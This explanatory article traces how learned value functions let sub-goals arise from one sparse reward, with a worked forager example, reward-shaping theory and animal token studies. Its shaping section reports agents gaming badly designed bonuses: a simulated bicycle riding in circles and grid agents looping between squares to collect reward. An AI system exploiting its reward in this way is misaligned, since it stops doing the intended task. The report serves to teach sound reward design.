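# How sub-goals can emerge from a single reward through learned value functions

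## Rewards, value functions and what counts as a sub-goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards and penalties rather than from examples of correct behaviour. The program, or agent, tries things, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Rewards are often rare; a chess program may receive 1 for a win and 0 for every move before it. Yet agents that learn this way come to value other things, such as captured pieces. Psychologists and computer scientists have long asked how this happens and whether these things should count as sub-goals.

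In the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a startup founder whose payoff, perhaps a billion dollars, comes once in ten years. He said people get through such a stretch by making up intermediate rewards for themselves, and asked how an AI might do the same. Sutton, who developed many of reinforcement learning's main methods and shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, answered with chess. A player wants to win the game but has to learn from nearer events, such as taking a piece. The player therefore keeps a running prediction of the final outcome. Taking a piece raises the prediction, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Likewise, the founder's progress makes the payoff look likelier, and that "rewards the steps along the way".

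Patel had asked about extra rewards, and Sutton answered by pointing to a prediction instead. Much of the disagreement about learned sub-goals is over whether a prediction can serve every function that a separate goal would.

### Reward, return and value

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a chess position or a camera image, and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. The environment then supplies a new observation and a number, the primary reward. When an agent eats, the reward in this sense is the number that its nervous system or a programmer's code produces, not the food.

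Learning aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the further away they are. Small differences in γ have large effects over many steps. If the founder makes one decision a day, the sale is about 3,650 steps away, and a billion dollars at that distance counts as roughly $26 million today if γ is 0.999, but only about a hundred-thousandth of a cent if γ is 0.99.

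The value of a situation s is the return the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. A value function is a learned estimate of this average, and the critic is the part of the agent that computes the estimate.

Golf shows how far value and reward can differ. Suppose every stroke earns a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole. The reward is the same from good and bad positions, but the value differs because it equals minus the number of strokes remaining. If the player can hole a putt from anywhere on the green, the green has a value of −1, and the ground within putting range of it has a value of −2. Value also depends on the player's policy. On one such hole, the tee is worth −6 to a player who only putts and −3 to a player who drives twice and then putts. Reaching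 the green earns no extra reward, but the green has a higher value than the ground around it.

In any large environment, an agent cannot store a separate value for each situation. It uses function approximation, which means estimating value from features, measurable properties of the observation such as "ball on the green" or "food is visible", and applying the same weights to those features everywhere. When the agent learns from one situation, its estimates also change for every other situation that shares the feature, so it can learn to value food in general rather than one particular berry.

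The critic could learn by averaging final outcomes, but a founder who waits a decade for an outcome would then learn only once a decade. Bootstrapping allows learning at every step by training each prediction toward the reward just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next step. This works because the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after. The target minus the old prediction is the temporal-difference (TD) error. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted, and the agent can use it immediately to correct the critic and make the last action more likely.

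In this scheme, increases in estimated value reinforce behavior, so a chess player who is a rook ahead gets no further reinforcement for staying a rook ahead. If the estimates hold steady, a player who wins a rook, loses one and wins another gets about one rook's worth of reinforcement in total. An extra reward for every capture would have rewarded the player twice. This is the practical difference between the intermediate rewards in Patel's question and the predictions in Sutton's answer.

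In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) compare the reward of reinforcement learning to an animal's primary reward, whose effect evolution has hard-wired because it bears on reproductive success. They compare the value function to secondary reward, in which learned predictions of reward act as rewards themselves. Some diagrams of reinforcement learning show a critic in the environment that issues the primary reward. This is different from the critic that estimates value, which Singh and colleagues call the adaptive critic and which is part of the agent and learns. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis add that primary rewards and values arise on different timescales, with an evolutionary search finding primary rewards that suit many environments and the individual then learning values that suit its own.

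### From secondary reinforcement to temporal-difference learning

The correspondence exists because part of the theory came from psychology. In the drive theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull, needs such as hunger and thirst energise behaviour, and anything that reduces a need reinforces the behaviour that preceded it. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies this reduction becomes a secondary reinforcer, which can reinforce behaviour in the same way. Singh and colleagues note that it loses this effect unless the primary reinforcer often accompanies it again.

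Hull's theory traced all motivation to bodily needs, either directly or through learning, but most psychologists came to reject that explanation for curiosity. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards, and the opportunity to explore stays attractive without being repeatedly paired with the satisfaction of a bodily need. Singh and colleagues therefore class exploration and play as primary rewards. An agent that seeks something other than food has not necessarily learned to do so, because evolution or a designer may have made it rewarding from the start.

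Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reached a similar mechanism without any apparent reference to animals. He started from the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess program might score positions with an evaluation function and improve that function as it played. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel gave a program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of board properties. The program scored each position as a weighted sum of such properties, and it had to learn the weights, including their signs. After each pair of moves, it adjusted the earlier position's score toward the score produced by a look-ahead search from the later position. It learned to play better than Samuel in eight or ten hours of machine play.

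Samuel's program, however, received no reward for winning. Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage by hand and let the other weights adapt around it. Predictions that only have to be consistent with one another can be useless, since a program that gives every position the same score is perfectly consistent. During long runs of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to set its largest weight back to zero before it improved again. He suspected that the program had settled on a local optimum, but scores that no longer tracked winning and losing would explain the decline equally well. Either way, the design lacked the primary reward that secondary reinforcement requires at the end of the chain.

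In 1961 Marvin Minsky discussed Samuel's work alongside secondary reinforcement. He sketched a learning machine with an extra unit that learns which outside signals tend to precede reward and gives reinforcement when they appear. If the machine could also learn what predicts those signals, it might be able to handle chains of subproblems. Minsky also recognized that because such a machine feeds its own reinforcement back into itself, its values may drift until they no longer serve any purpose.

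The same discussion contains a different proposal, which addresses what Minsky named the credit-assignment problem. If winning a chess game took a million decisions, a single win or loss would give very little information about any one of them. Minsky endorsed the computer scientist Allen Newell's remedy of dividing the problem into explicit goals and subgoals, and reinforcing the subgoals whenever the goal above them succeeds. Unlike the secondary-reinforcement scheme, where nobody sets any subgoals and whatever has come to predict reward fills the role, Newell's scheme starts with subgoals and uses reinforcement to sort the good from the bad. Later research has pursued both approaches.

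The idea received little attention for a decade, until Harry Klopf took up part of it in 1972. Sutton and Barto built on his work, and by 1981 they had a model of animal conditioning that learned from the difference between successive predictions. In 1988 Sutton published TD learning as a general method of prediction. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with both men, Barto still explains the method by its origin in animal learning theory, "where predictors of reward act as reward themselves".

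### Four senses of "sub-goal"

People use "sub-goal" for several things that can occur separately. The golfer can illustrate all of them.

1. A feature raises the predicted return. The critic rates a ball on the green above a ball in the rough. A television commentator can make the same judgement without touching a club.
2. The agent steers toward the condition for that reason. The golfer aims at the green because a ball there is one putt from the hole.
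3. The condition has its own target, stopping rule and behaviour, so the agent can reuse it. "Get onto the green" becomes a task that the golfer can practise alone, knows to be over when the ball comes to rest there, and can take to another course.
4. The agent keeps pursuing the condition when it no longer brings reward. The greenkeeper moves the hole out to the fairway, and the golfer goes on playing for the green.

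Each later case, from a small foraging calculation to language models, has to pass these four tests separately because they require different evidence. The critic's output can show that a feature raises predicted return, but not that the feature causes reward. Applause from the gallery, for example, predicts a golfer's low score without causing it. To show that a feature steers the agent, one has to observe what the agent does, and preferably alter the critic's estimate to see whether the actions change.

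Reuse requires more than a well-practised behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals control rational behaviour and can be combined with other goals and with new knowledge about the world. In their example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averages its routes for the two situations, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals first and then plans a route, it collects all three. Separately represented targets can be combined in this way, unlike habits of walking a certain path.

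Persistence is the hardest of the four to interpret, because psychologists tend to read it as a sign of habit rather than of a goal. In a devaluation test, the experimenter makes a rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. Abel and Ho explain that a rat that stops visiting the old spot gives evidence of having a goal, whereas continued visits suggest a habit. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that the spot has become a goal in its own right. Shutting the door the rat usually uses would help distinguish the two, because a rat that then finds another way round is pursuing the place, while one that makes the same turns into the closed door is repeating a movement. The timing of the test also matters, because any learned value persists for a while after it stops being useful, until enough unrewarded experiences have corrected it, and an agent that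 has stopped learning will never correct it.

### Does value learning supply sub-goals?

On one view, a value function already does the job of sub-goals, because the agent chooses actions that lead to higher-valued situations. If the values are exact for the best possible policy, an agent that looks only one step ahead and picks the best option also does best in the long run, so a separate list of sub-goals would not improve its choices. A golfer with such values would aim for the green without being told to, because the best stroke from far out is one that reaches it, where the golfer can putt. Value predictions are also learned from the final reward, unlike hand-made intermediate rewards. A chess agent that earns a bonus for each capture may chase pieces and lose the game, while one that predicts winning will give up a piece when the sacrifice improves its chances. Sutton, who plays chess,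 told Patel he was impressed that DeepMind's program AlphaZero gives up material for positional advantage and waits a long time for the benefit.

The opposing view is that a value function alone does not supply sub-goals. The critic outputs a number that, in Sutton's description, indicates how well things are going for the agent. A hungry agent beside food and a thirsty agent beside water may both have a value of 4.3, and that number does not record which need is about to be met, what to do about it or when the job is finished. To reuse "get food" under a different reward, an agent must store that goal separately from its value estimate for the current reward. On this view, hierarchy needs further machinery, such as options, which combine a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Minsky thought that no learning scheme could be very general without at least a hierarchical use of earlier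 results. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton treats options as a separate technology, one of several that have yet to reach their full power. Barto and colleagues trace their interest in intrinsic motivation to the problem of constructing hierarchies of reusable skills, which suggests that value functions alone had not solved it.

Patel also doubted whether TD learning carries enough information for someone learning a new job. Sutton was not sure, and attributed most of that learning to another part of the agent, its model of what its actions lead to. The model learns from everything the agent senses and only in small part from reward.

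Value learning can produce sub-goals in the sense of valued features, and these features steer behavior once the policy follows the values. If the agent keeps learning, a sub-goal should fade once it stops leading to reward, so lasting persistence would need another explanation. The two answers disagree mainly about reuse, and the critic's single output can't settle that question, because a network that outputs one number may still compute "food nearby" and "water nearby" separately. The rest of the agent may or may not be able to use those separate signals.

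## A worked example: how food acquires value from a reward for survival

Suppose a forager's only reward is 1 for surviving the day. Every day it passes through three situations in the same order. In A it sees a digging stick, in B it holds the stick, and in C it holds food it dug up. Then it eats, survives, and the episode ends. Picking up the stick and digging up the food earn no reward.

The forager's critic is a table with one number for each situation. After every step it applies the one-step TD update:

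V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the forager has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, and R is the reward for the step. The bracketed term is the TD error, and the step size α is the fraction of that error the critic corrects. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. The end of the episode always has value 0 because no reward can follow it.

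### Three days of foraging

On the first day, the step from A to B brings no reward and leads to a situation worth 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. The same happens at the step from B to C. At the last step, the forager receives 1 where the critic predicted 0, so the value of C rises halfway, to 0.5, and the critic now assigns some value to food but still none to sticks.

On the second day the step from B to C still brings no reward, but C is now worth 0.5. The target for B is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B's value moves halfway there, to 0.225. C's value rises to 0.75. A's value stays at 0 until the third day, when its target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 and its value rises to 0.101.

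| After day | A: stick in view | B: stick in hand | C: food in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

At the limits, every error is zero because C equals the reward, B equals 0.9 times C, and A equals 0.9 times B. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that TD learning with a table converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. Nothing in this chain is random, so even a fixed step size is enough for convergence.

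Value reaches the earlier situations late and then builds up slowly. C passes 90% of its limit on day 4, B on day 7 and A on day 9. After n days, the fractions of their limits that C, B and A have reached equal the chances of getting at least one, two and three heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Part of the delay comes from the order of the updates. If the critic worked backwards through the first day, from the meal to the stick, it would raise C to 0.5, B to 0.225 and A to 0.101 that day.

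Monte Carlo learning, which trains each value on the final outcome, would also have been quicker here. On the first day it would have moved C to 0.5, B to 0.45 and A to 0.405. It does worse when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the forager has learned the values in the bottom row and one day digs with a sharp stone instead of a stick, gets the food, and is then killed by a leopard. A Monte Carlo learner values the stone at 0 because the day ended in death. A TD learner raises the stone's value to 0.45 as soon as the forager gets the food, and the leopard lowers only the value of C. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off. Monte Carlo targets are unbiased because they use the actual return, while TD targets include the errors of the next estimate but vary less because fewer chance events affect them.

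### What "recursive" means here

The value of A depends on the value of B, which depends on the value of C, which depends on the reward:

V(A) = γV(B) = γ²V(C) = γ² × 1 = 0.81

The learning is recursive because the same rule applies at every level and each level's result is used to compute the one before it. The reward enters the calculation once, at the end. When the critic updates the value of A, it uses only the stored value of B, without reference to food or survival.

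Programmers also use the word "sub-goal" for something with more structure. A recursive program for staying alive might start a routine called "survive", which calls "get food", which calls "get stick", with each routine returning control to its caller when it finishes. The forager's critic has no such stack of calls. It doesn't record why B is worth 0.9 or test whether the forager has finished getting the stick. If the stick became useful for fending off leopards instead, and holding it were still worth 0.9, the critic's value for A would not change.

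The critic does supply immediate reinforcement. On the third day, the step from A to B produces a TD error of 0.2025, which reinforces picking up the stick for the first time, two steps before the reward arrives. Once the values have reached their limits, picking up the stick produces no error and no further reinforcement, but walking past it into a situation worth 0 produces an error of −0.81. The learned values then maintain the behaviour because departures from it produce negative errors. By this point the stick is a sub-goal in the first two of the four senses, since it raises the predicted return and the forager steers toward it for that reason.

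### Taking the reward away

Suppose the food goes bad, so eating it no longer keeps the forager alive and the reward falls to 0. The values start at their limits, and the forager keeps foraging as before.

| Days without reward | A: stick in view | B: stick in hand | C: food in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
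| 5 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

After one day, C's value has halved, while those of B and A have not changed, because the steps leading to B and C went exactly as predicted. The loss travels back along the chain at the same speed as the gain did. A takes five days to lose half its value, by which time C has lost 97%.

By the third day the ranking has reversed, and the critic assigns a higher value to seeing a stick than to having food in the hand. But from that day on, picking up the stick leads to a worse outcome than predicted, with an error of −0.20 on the third day and −0.30 on the fourth. The policy therefore learns to leave the stick alone while the critic still assigns a high value to seeing one.

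The pace depends heavily on the step size. With α at 0.01, C takes 69 unrewarded days to lose half its value and A takes about 267. The pace also depends on whether the forager keeps digging, since a table entry changes only when the forager visits that situation. If the forager stops digging on the fourth day, C stays at 0.125 indefinitely.

These figures give a standard for judging persistence, the fourth sense of sub-goal. To show that the stick has become a goal in its own right, we would need to see the agent pursue it for longer than the step size and the number of unrewarded visits can explain. The same standard applies to animals during extinction, the psychologists' term for the fading of a learned response once reward stops.

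### Food is worth more to a hungry forager

The table treats "food in hand" as one situation with one value. But food matters to survival mainly when the forager is hungry, and an agent in a large environment has to work this out from features. Suppose the true survival values are as follows:

| | Food near | No food near | Difference food makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
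| Sated | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The simplest critic adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

V = b + w₁ × hungry + w₂ × food

"Hungry" and "food" are 1 when true and 0 when false. With the four cases weighted equally, the best fit gives food a coefficient equal to the average of its two effects, (0.70 + 0.05)/2 = 0.375. Hunger's coefficient is −0.375 and the constant b is 0.7375. All four predictions are wrong by 0.1625. The formula predicts 0.74 instead of 0.90 for a hungry forager beside food, and 1.11 for a sated one, which is impossible because the most anyone can collect is 1.

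Such errors matter once they guide behaviour. Suppose that reaching the food means crossing open ground, which lowers the chance of survival by 0.2. A forager should cross only when hungry, but the additive forager crosses whether hungry or sated because it values food at 0.375 in every condition. The error also affects the stick's value. For a sated forager, the extra value passed back from food to the stick should be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, but the additive critic passes back 0.34.

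The best additive weight on food also depends on how often the forager is hungry. If it is hungry on only one visit in ten, and food is equally common whether it is hungry or sated, the weight drops to 0.115, and the forager wouldn't cross the open ground even when starving. No choice of weights solves the problem, because survival roughly requires food when the forager is hungry but not when it is sated, and a sum of separate contributions cannot express that dependence.

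A third feature that is 1 only when the forager is hungry and food is near removes the difficulty:

V = 0.90 − 0.70 × hungry + 0.05 × food + 0.65 × (hungry and food)

This reproduces all four values exactly. A designer could add the combined feature by hand, as Samuel did with the board properties in his checkers program, or a neural network can learn it. The network has hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and, in the common type called a ReLU, outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes hungry + food − 1 outputs 1 when the forager is hungry and food is present, and 0 in the other three cases, which is the combined feature.

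TD errors can build such a unit. When the network learns from an error, it changes each incoming weight of an active unit in proportion to the product of the error, the unit's outgoing weight and the input. If a unit with a positive outgoing weight happens to be active when a hungry forager finds food and does better than predicted, its weights from "hungry" and "food" both grow. When a sated forager finds food and the prediction is too high, the weight from "food" and the unit's constant term shrink, until food alone no longer activates the unit. The survival reward has then shaped both what the unit responds to and how much its response affects the predicted value.

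### Which features TD learning produces

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that this happens in a family of artificial tasks. In these tasks, value depends on squares and pairwise products of the entries in the observation, and "hungry and food" is a product of that kind. The critic has one layer of ReLU units and sees only the raw entries. Its first informative TD update already shifts the hidden units toward the relevant products. For an observation with d entries, given plentiful data and a wide network, this update moves the critic's predictions 2(d + 1) times as far toward the product signal as an otherwise identical update that changes only the output weights. With ten entries, that is 22 times as far.

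They also studied a version in which reward comes only at the last stage, as it does for the forager. Learning moves back one stage per update. The value of an earlier stage begins to change while the estimate it is based on is still poor, as B's did on the second day, when C had only half its proper value. The number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages times d.

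In these tasks, an agent that kept acting at random would have the same expected reward from every state before the last stage. States in the earlier stages differ in value only because the training targets assume that the agent will choose the better action next. For the same reason, a digging stick has no value to a forager that never digs. However, Li and colleagues gave each stage its own network, so nothing learned about a feature at one stage could carry over to another. Their proof shows that bootstrapping can create the right features stage by stage, but it leaves open whether a single network would learn a general notion of food.

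Monte Carlo learning also trains hidden units, but in general it does not arrive at the same features, even though both methods estimate the same values. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* for a critic with a limited number of features that has to predict, from every state, how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state under a fixed policy. These predictions form a large table, which the features have to compress.

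With Monte Carlo training, the table is fixed in advance, and the features converge to the compression that reproduces it with the smallest squared error. These features span the table's leading singular vectors. With TD training, the targets come from the critic's own features one step later, so the features can stop changing only if their expected values at the next step can be computed from their current values. This is called spanning an invariant subspace of the transition matrix. Many sets of features meet this condition, but Le Lan and colleagues showed that only the set with the largest eigenvalues is stable, so a small disturbance would drive training away from any of the others. A feature with an eigenvalue near 1 changes little, on average, from one step to the next. For a forager that wanders between a fertile valley and a barren plateau, "in the valley" is such a feature, while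 "standing on a loose rock" is not.

The two methods learn the same features when every move is as likely as its reverse. Foraging is mostly one-way, since the stick comes before the food, so the methods generally learn different features. In 30 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, the features both methods learned matched the predictions.

The forager's chain is a special case, because if surviving the day returns the forager to A the next day, the three situations form a loop. Le Lan and colleagues use this same loop to show that a critic's features can fail to converge. When the critic has two features, they keep rotating for as long as training continues. Le Lan and colleagues also proved that the rotation does no harm, because every version of the features works equally well, on average over possible rewards, for learning the value function by TD.

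The theorem concerns a critic that predicts visits to every state, so it does not imply that the forager's critic will contain a food unit. For a critic that predicts only survival, any features from which the survival value can be computed satisfy the more general condition in the same paper, and these need not include anything recognisable as food or hunger. The proof also assumes that changing the features of one state leaves those of every other state unchanged. This is untrue of neural networks, which the paper names as the next case to study. Finding out whether a trained critic separates food from hunger therefore requires examining one, as researchers have done in the survival game discussed later.

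### Why learned values add no second objective

The forager now has three learned values besides its reward, and it learns from rises and falls in them all day. One might suspect that it is now pursuing four things. Adding up the TD errors over a day shows that it is not. Each later error counts for less, by the same discounting as the rewards:

[0 + γV(B) − V(A)] + γ[0 + γV(C) − V(B)] + γ²[1 − V(C)] = γ² − V(A)

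V(B) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, and cancels. V(C) cancels in the same way. What remains is the return from A, which is 0.81, minus the value the critic gave A at the start. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it works for a chain of any length:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G₀ − V(s₀)

Here δ is the TD error at each step. On the third day, for example, the errors were 0.2025, 0.45 and 0.25. Their discounted sum is 0.2025 + 0.405 + 0.2025 = 0.81, and the critic's value for A was 0 at the start of that day.

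The intermediate values cancel even when they are very wrong. If A is 0.3, B is −2 and C is 5, the errors are −2.1, 6.5 and −4, and their discounted sum is 0.51, which is again 0.81 minus 0.3. The textbook chapter *RL temporal difference learning* derives the identity for values that do not change during the episode. In the forager's table, the sum stays exact even during learning, because no entry changes between the forager's arrival in a situation and its departure. With shared features, the sum is only approximate, because an update made at A also changes the estimate for B.

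The forager cannot change the value the critic assigned to its starting point before it acted, so the behaviour that gives the largest sum of TD errors from there also gives the largest return. Learned values divide the credit for survival among the steps that led to it, without adding anything else for the forager to maximise.

This guarantee applies to the whole day, not to each step. With the absurd values above, picking up the stick produced an error of −2.1 even though it was the right action, and a policy that learns from single errors would have been pushed away from it. Individual steps become trustworthy when the values are accurate for the current policy. The errors then average zero at every step under that policy, and the average error after some other action measures how much better or worse that action is than the forager's usual behaviour.

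### Paying for a change in value and paying for value itself

The same algebra answers a question that designers of reinforcement learning systems face when rewards are rare. They often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, and the additions can go wrong. In a well-known case a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for riding toward its goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that is safe:

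F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, only additions of this form guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. If Φ is the learned value function, the reward plus F is the TD error, so an agent that learns from TD errors in effect receives a shaped reward with its own predictions as the potential.

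By contrast, rewarding the forager with the raw value of each situation it enters can make never eating the best policy. Suppose that in C it can either eat, which brings the survival reward of 1 and ends the day, or put the food down, which takes it back to B, and then pick it up again. In addition to the survival reward, it receives 0.9 whenever it enters B and 1 whenever it enters C. Putting the food down and picking it up forever brings 0.9, then 1, then 0.9 and so on, for a discounted total of 1.8/0.19, or about 9.5, while eating immediately brings only 1.

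| From C, with food in hand | Eat at once | Put the food down and pick it up forever |
|---|---|---|
| Survival reward only | 1 | 0 |
| Plus the raw value of each situation entered | 1 | 9.5 |
| Plus the discounted change in value | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, putting the food down gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and picking it up again gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Repeating this loop forever gives a discounted total of −1. Eating gives the reward of 1 and loses a potential of 1, for a total of 0. Both totals are 1 lower than with the survival reward alone, so the advantage of eating is unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against describing this as a rule that loops give no reward. Single steps around a loop may give a positive reward, but the discounted sum of the shaping rewards from a given starting point is the same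 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

Psychologists' accounts of secondary reward therefore need careful reading. A rise in the prediction can reinforce behaviour without changing the agent's goal, but rewarding the agent for the level of the prediction at every step gives it a reason to stay wherever that level is high. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), which trained agents with values learned from observation, notes that an agent that directly maximises such a value can also get stuck wherever the estimate is wrong, and offers the potential-based form as an alternative.

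Even a bonus that is paid only once can change which route the forager prefers. Suppose the forager can also walk from A to a berry bush and eat there. This takes two steps instead of three, so the return is 0.9, compared with 0.81 for the stick route. A one-time bonus of 0.3 for picking up the stick raises the stick route's return to 1.11, so the forager now prefers it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about milestone bonuses in general: paying them once avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. A potential can give the same bonus for picking up the stick, but the bonus is later taken back. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.

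The potential therefore has to be zero when an episode ends, because no later step can cancel what is added there. If a designer gave starvation a potential of 2, a forager that starved while holding the stick would keep 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, twice the 0.9 that going on to survive is worth from that point. A critic that assigns a value of 0 to the end of every episode automatically meets this requirement.

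Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn a value for each action in each situation. One starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its values. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections to their values, and they choose actions with identical probabilities as long as their choices depend only on differences between the values of the available actions. A potential therefore works like prior knowledge about where reward is likely to be found. In the forager's chain, a potential equal to the final values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 makes the shaped reward zero at every step, because there is nothing left to learn. Wiewiora's proof applies to tables of values, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks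 without qualification.

Unlike a fixed potential, an agent's values change as it learns. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that covers this case. The best policy stays the same if the extra reward at each step is the potential of the new situation when the agent arrives, minus the potential of the previous situation when the agent left it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the agent an explicit extra reward that uses its current value estimate as the potential. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

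Their own experiments show how much the form of a bonus matters. The agent had to cross a small grid through one opening in a line of wall or lava, seeing only the squares near it. Some agents received a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. Others received a bonus based on the same distances for moving closer, but no penalty for moving away. These agents could accumulate about 2.0 in discounted bonus by stepping back and forth between two squares, similar to what they would get for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and they went round in loops in almost every test. With the potential, all 10 agents learned the wall task and 7 of 10 learned the lava task.

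However, a safe form did not guarantee good learning. In the lava task, the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping because it ignores the lava. A potential based on the shortest open path, which is closer to the true value, clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential also raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. These potentials were negative far from the goal, and dying reset them to zero, so dying gave an immediate reward. Halfway along, stepping into lava gave about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal gave about 0.12. The shaping total over the whole episode was the same whether the agent died or reached the goal, and the agents did learn to avoid the lava, but only after many deaths. The forager's values are positive, so the same rule has the opposite effect, and dying with the stick in hand produces an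 error of −0.9.

Designers who know the useful milestones in advance can write them into a potential. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name sub-goals for navigation and robot tasks and let the potential rise each time the agent achieved the next one. This sped up learning more than the other sub-goal methods they tried, including a potential that was high only at the sub-goals. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, found a similar result for ordinary rewards. On a chain of 60 states with 19 evenly spaced sub-goals, rewards that increased toward the goal made learning faster than rewarding only the goal and penalizing each step, while giving every sub-goal the same reward made it slower. The forager's values also increase toward the goal, though nobody designed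 them to. They rise from 0.81 at the sight of the stick to 0.9 with the stick in hand and 1 with the food.

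## Animals: learned rewards, tokens and dopamine

The forager's critic passed value back through three situations, and the same arithmetic would work for thirty. Psychologists have tested how far real animals pass value back by placing signals between an action and food. A signal just before food is one link away from it, and a signal that predicts that signal is two links away.

### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

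In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave one grape per chip. *Payday for Primates*, a popular account of the work published in Natural History in 1947, reports that the chimpanzees were less interested in the chips than in toys until they learned to exchange the chips for grapes. Brass slugs fitted the same slot but produced no grapes. Within days the chimpanzees were ignoring the slugs and stealing chips from one another.

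Wolfe then gave them a machine with a weighted handle. At first each lift earned a grape, and later it earned a chip to spend afterwards. The chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes but would not work for slugs. In one ten-minute session a male called Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips. Another chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips, while Moos and a female called Bimba worked for chips they could not spend until the next day.

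A day is a long delay, but the hierarchy is shallow because lifting the handle earns a chip and the chip leads directly to a grape. The chip's value also depended on how many the animal already had. When Moos started with 30 free chips, he lifted the handle 13 times, compared with at least 100 on most occasions when he started with none. A critic that assigned every chip the same value would not predict this difference.

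Later token experiments appear to involve more levels of learned reward. Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, explains that if 20 responses earn a token and an animal needs 10 tokens before it can exchange any, this resembles a chain of ten stages. Rats have kept working when they needed six tokens for an exchange. However, all the tokens look alike and the animal eventually trades each one for food, so it could manage with one learned value for tokens and perhaps another for how many it has.

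Natural History also describes Trader, a capuchin monkey that exchanged coloured chips for different foods. Trader sometimes offered green chips, which bought bread he would not eat, and yellow chips, which bought nothing. Zoo visitors had previously given him treats in return for stones, straw and bits of wood. If he had learned from this that handing over objects brings food, even a worthless chip would have some value to him because it is also an object he can hand over. His offers may therefore not be a case of a sub-goal persisting after it stopped leading to reward, though they look like one.

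### Cues that predict other cues

Second-order conditioning tests depth more directly, because the second cue never comes just before food. Ivan Pavlov's laboratory first taught a dog that a ticking metronome meant food. It then showed the dog a black square before the metronome, without food, and the dog began to salivate at the square. Pavlov could not add a third cue using food. Using an electric shock instead, he reached a third cue but not a fourth.

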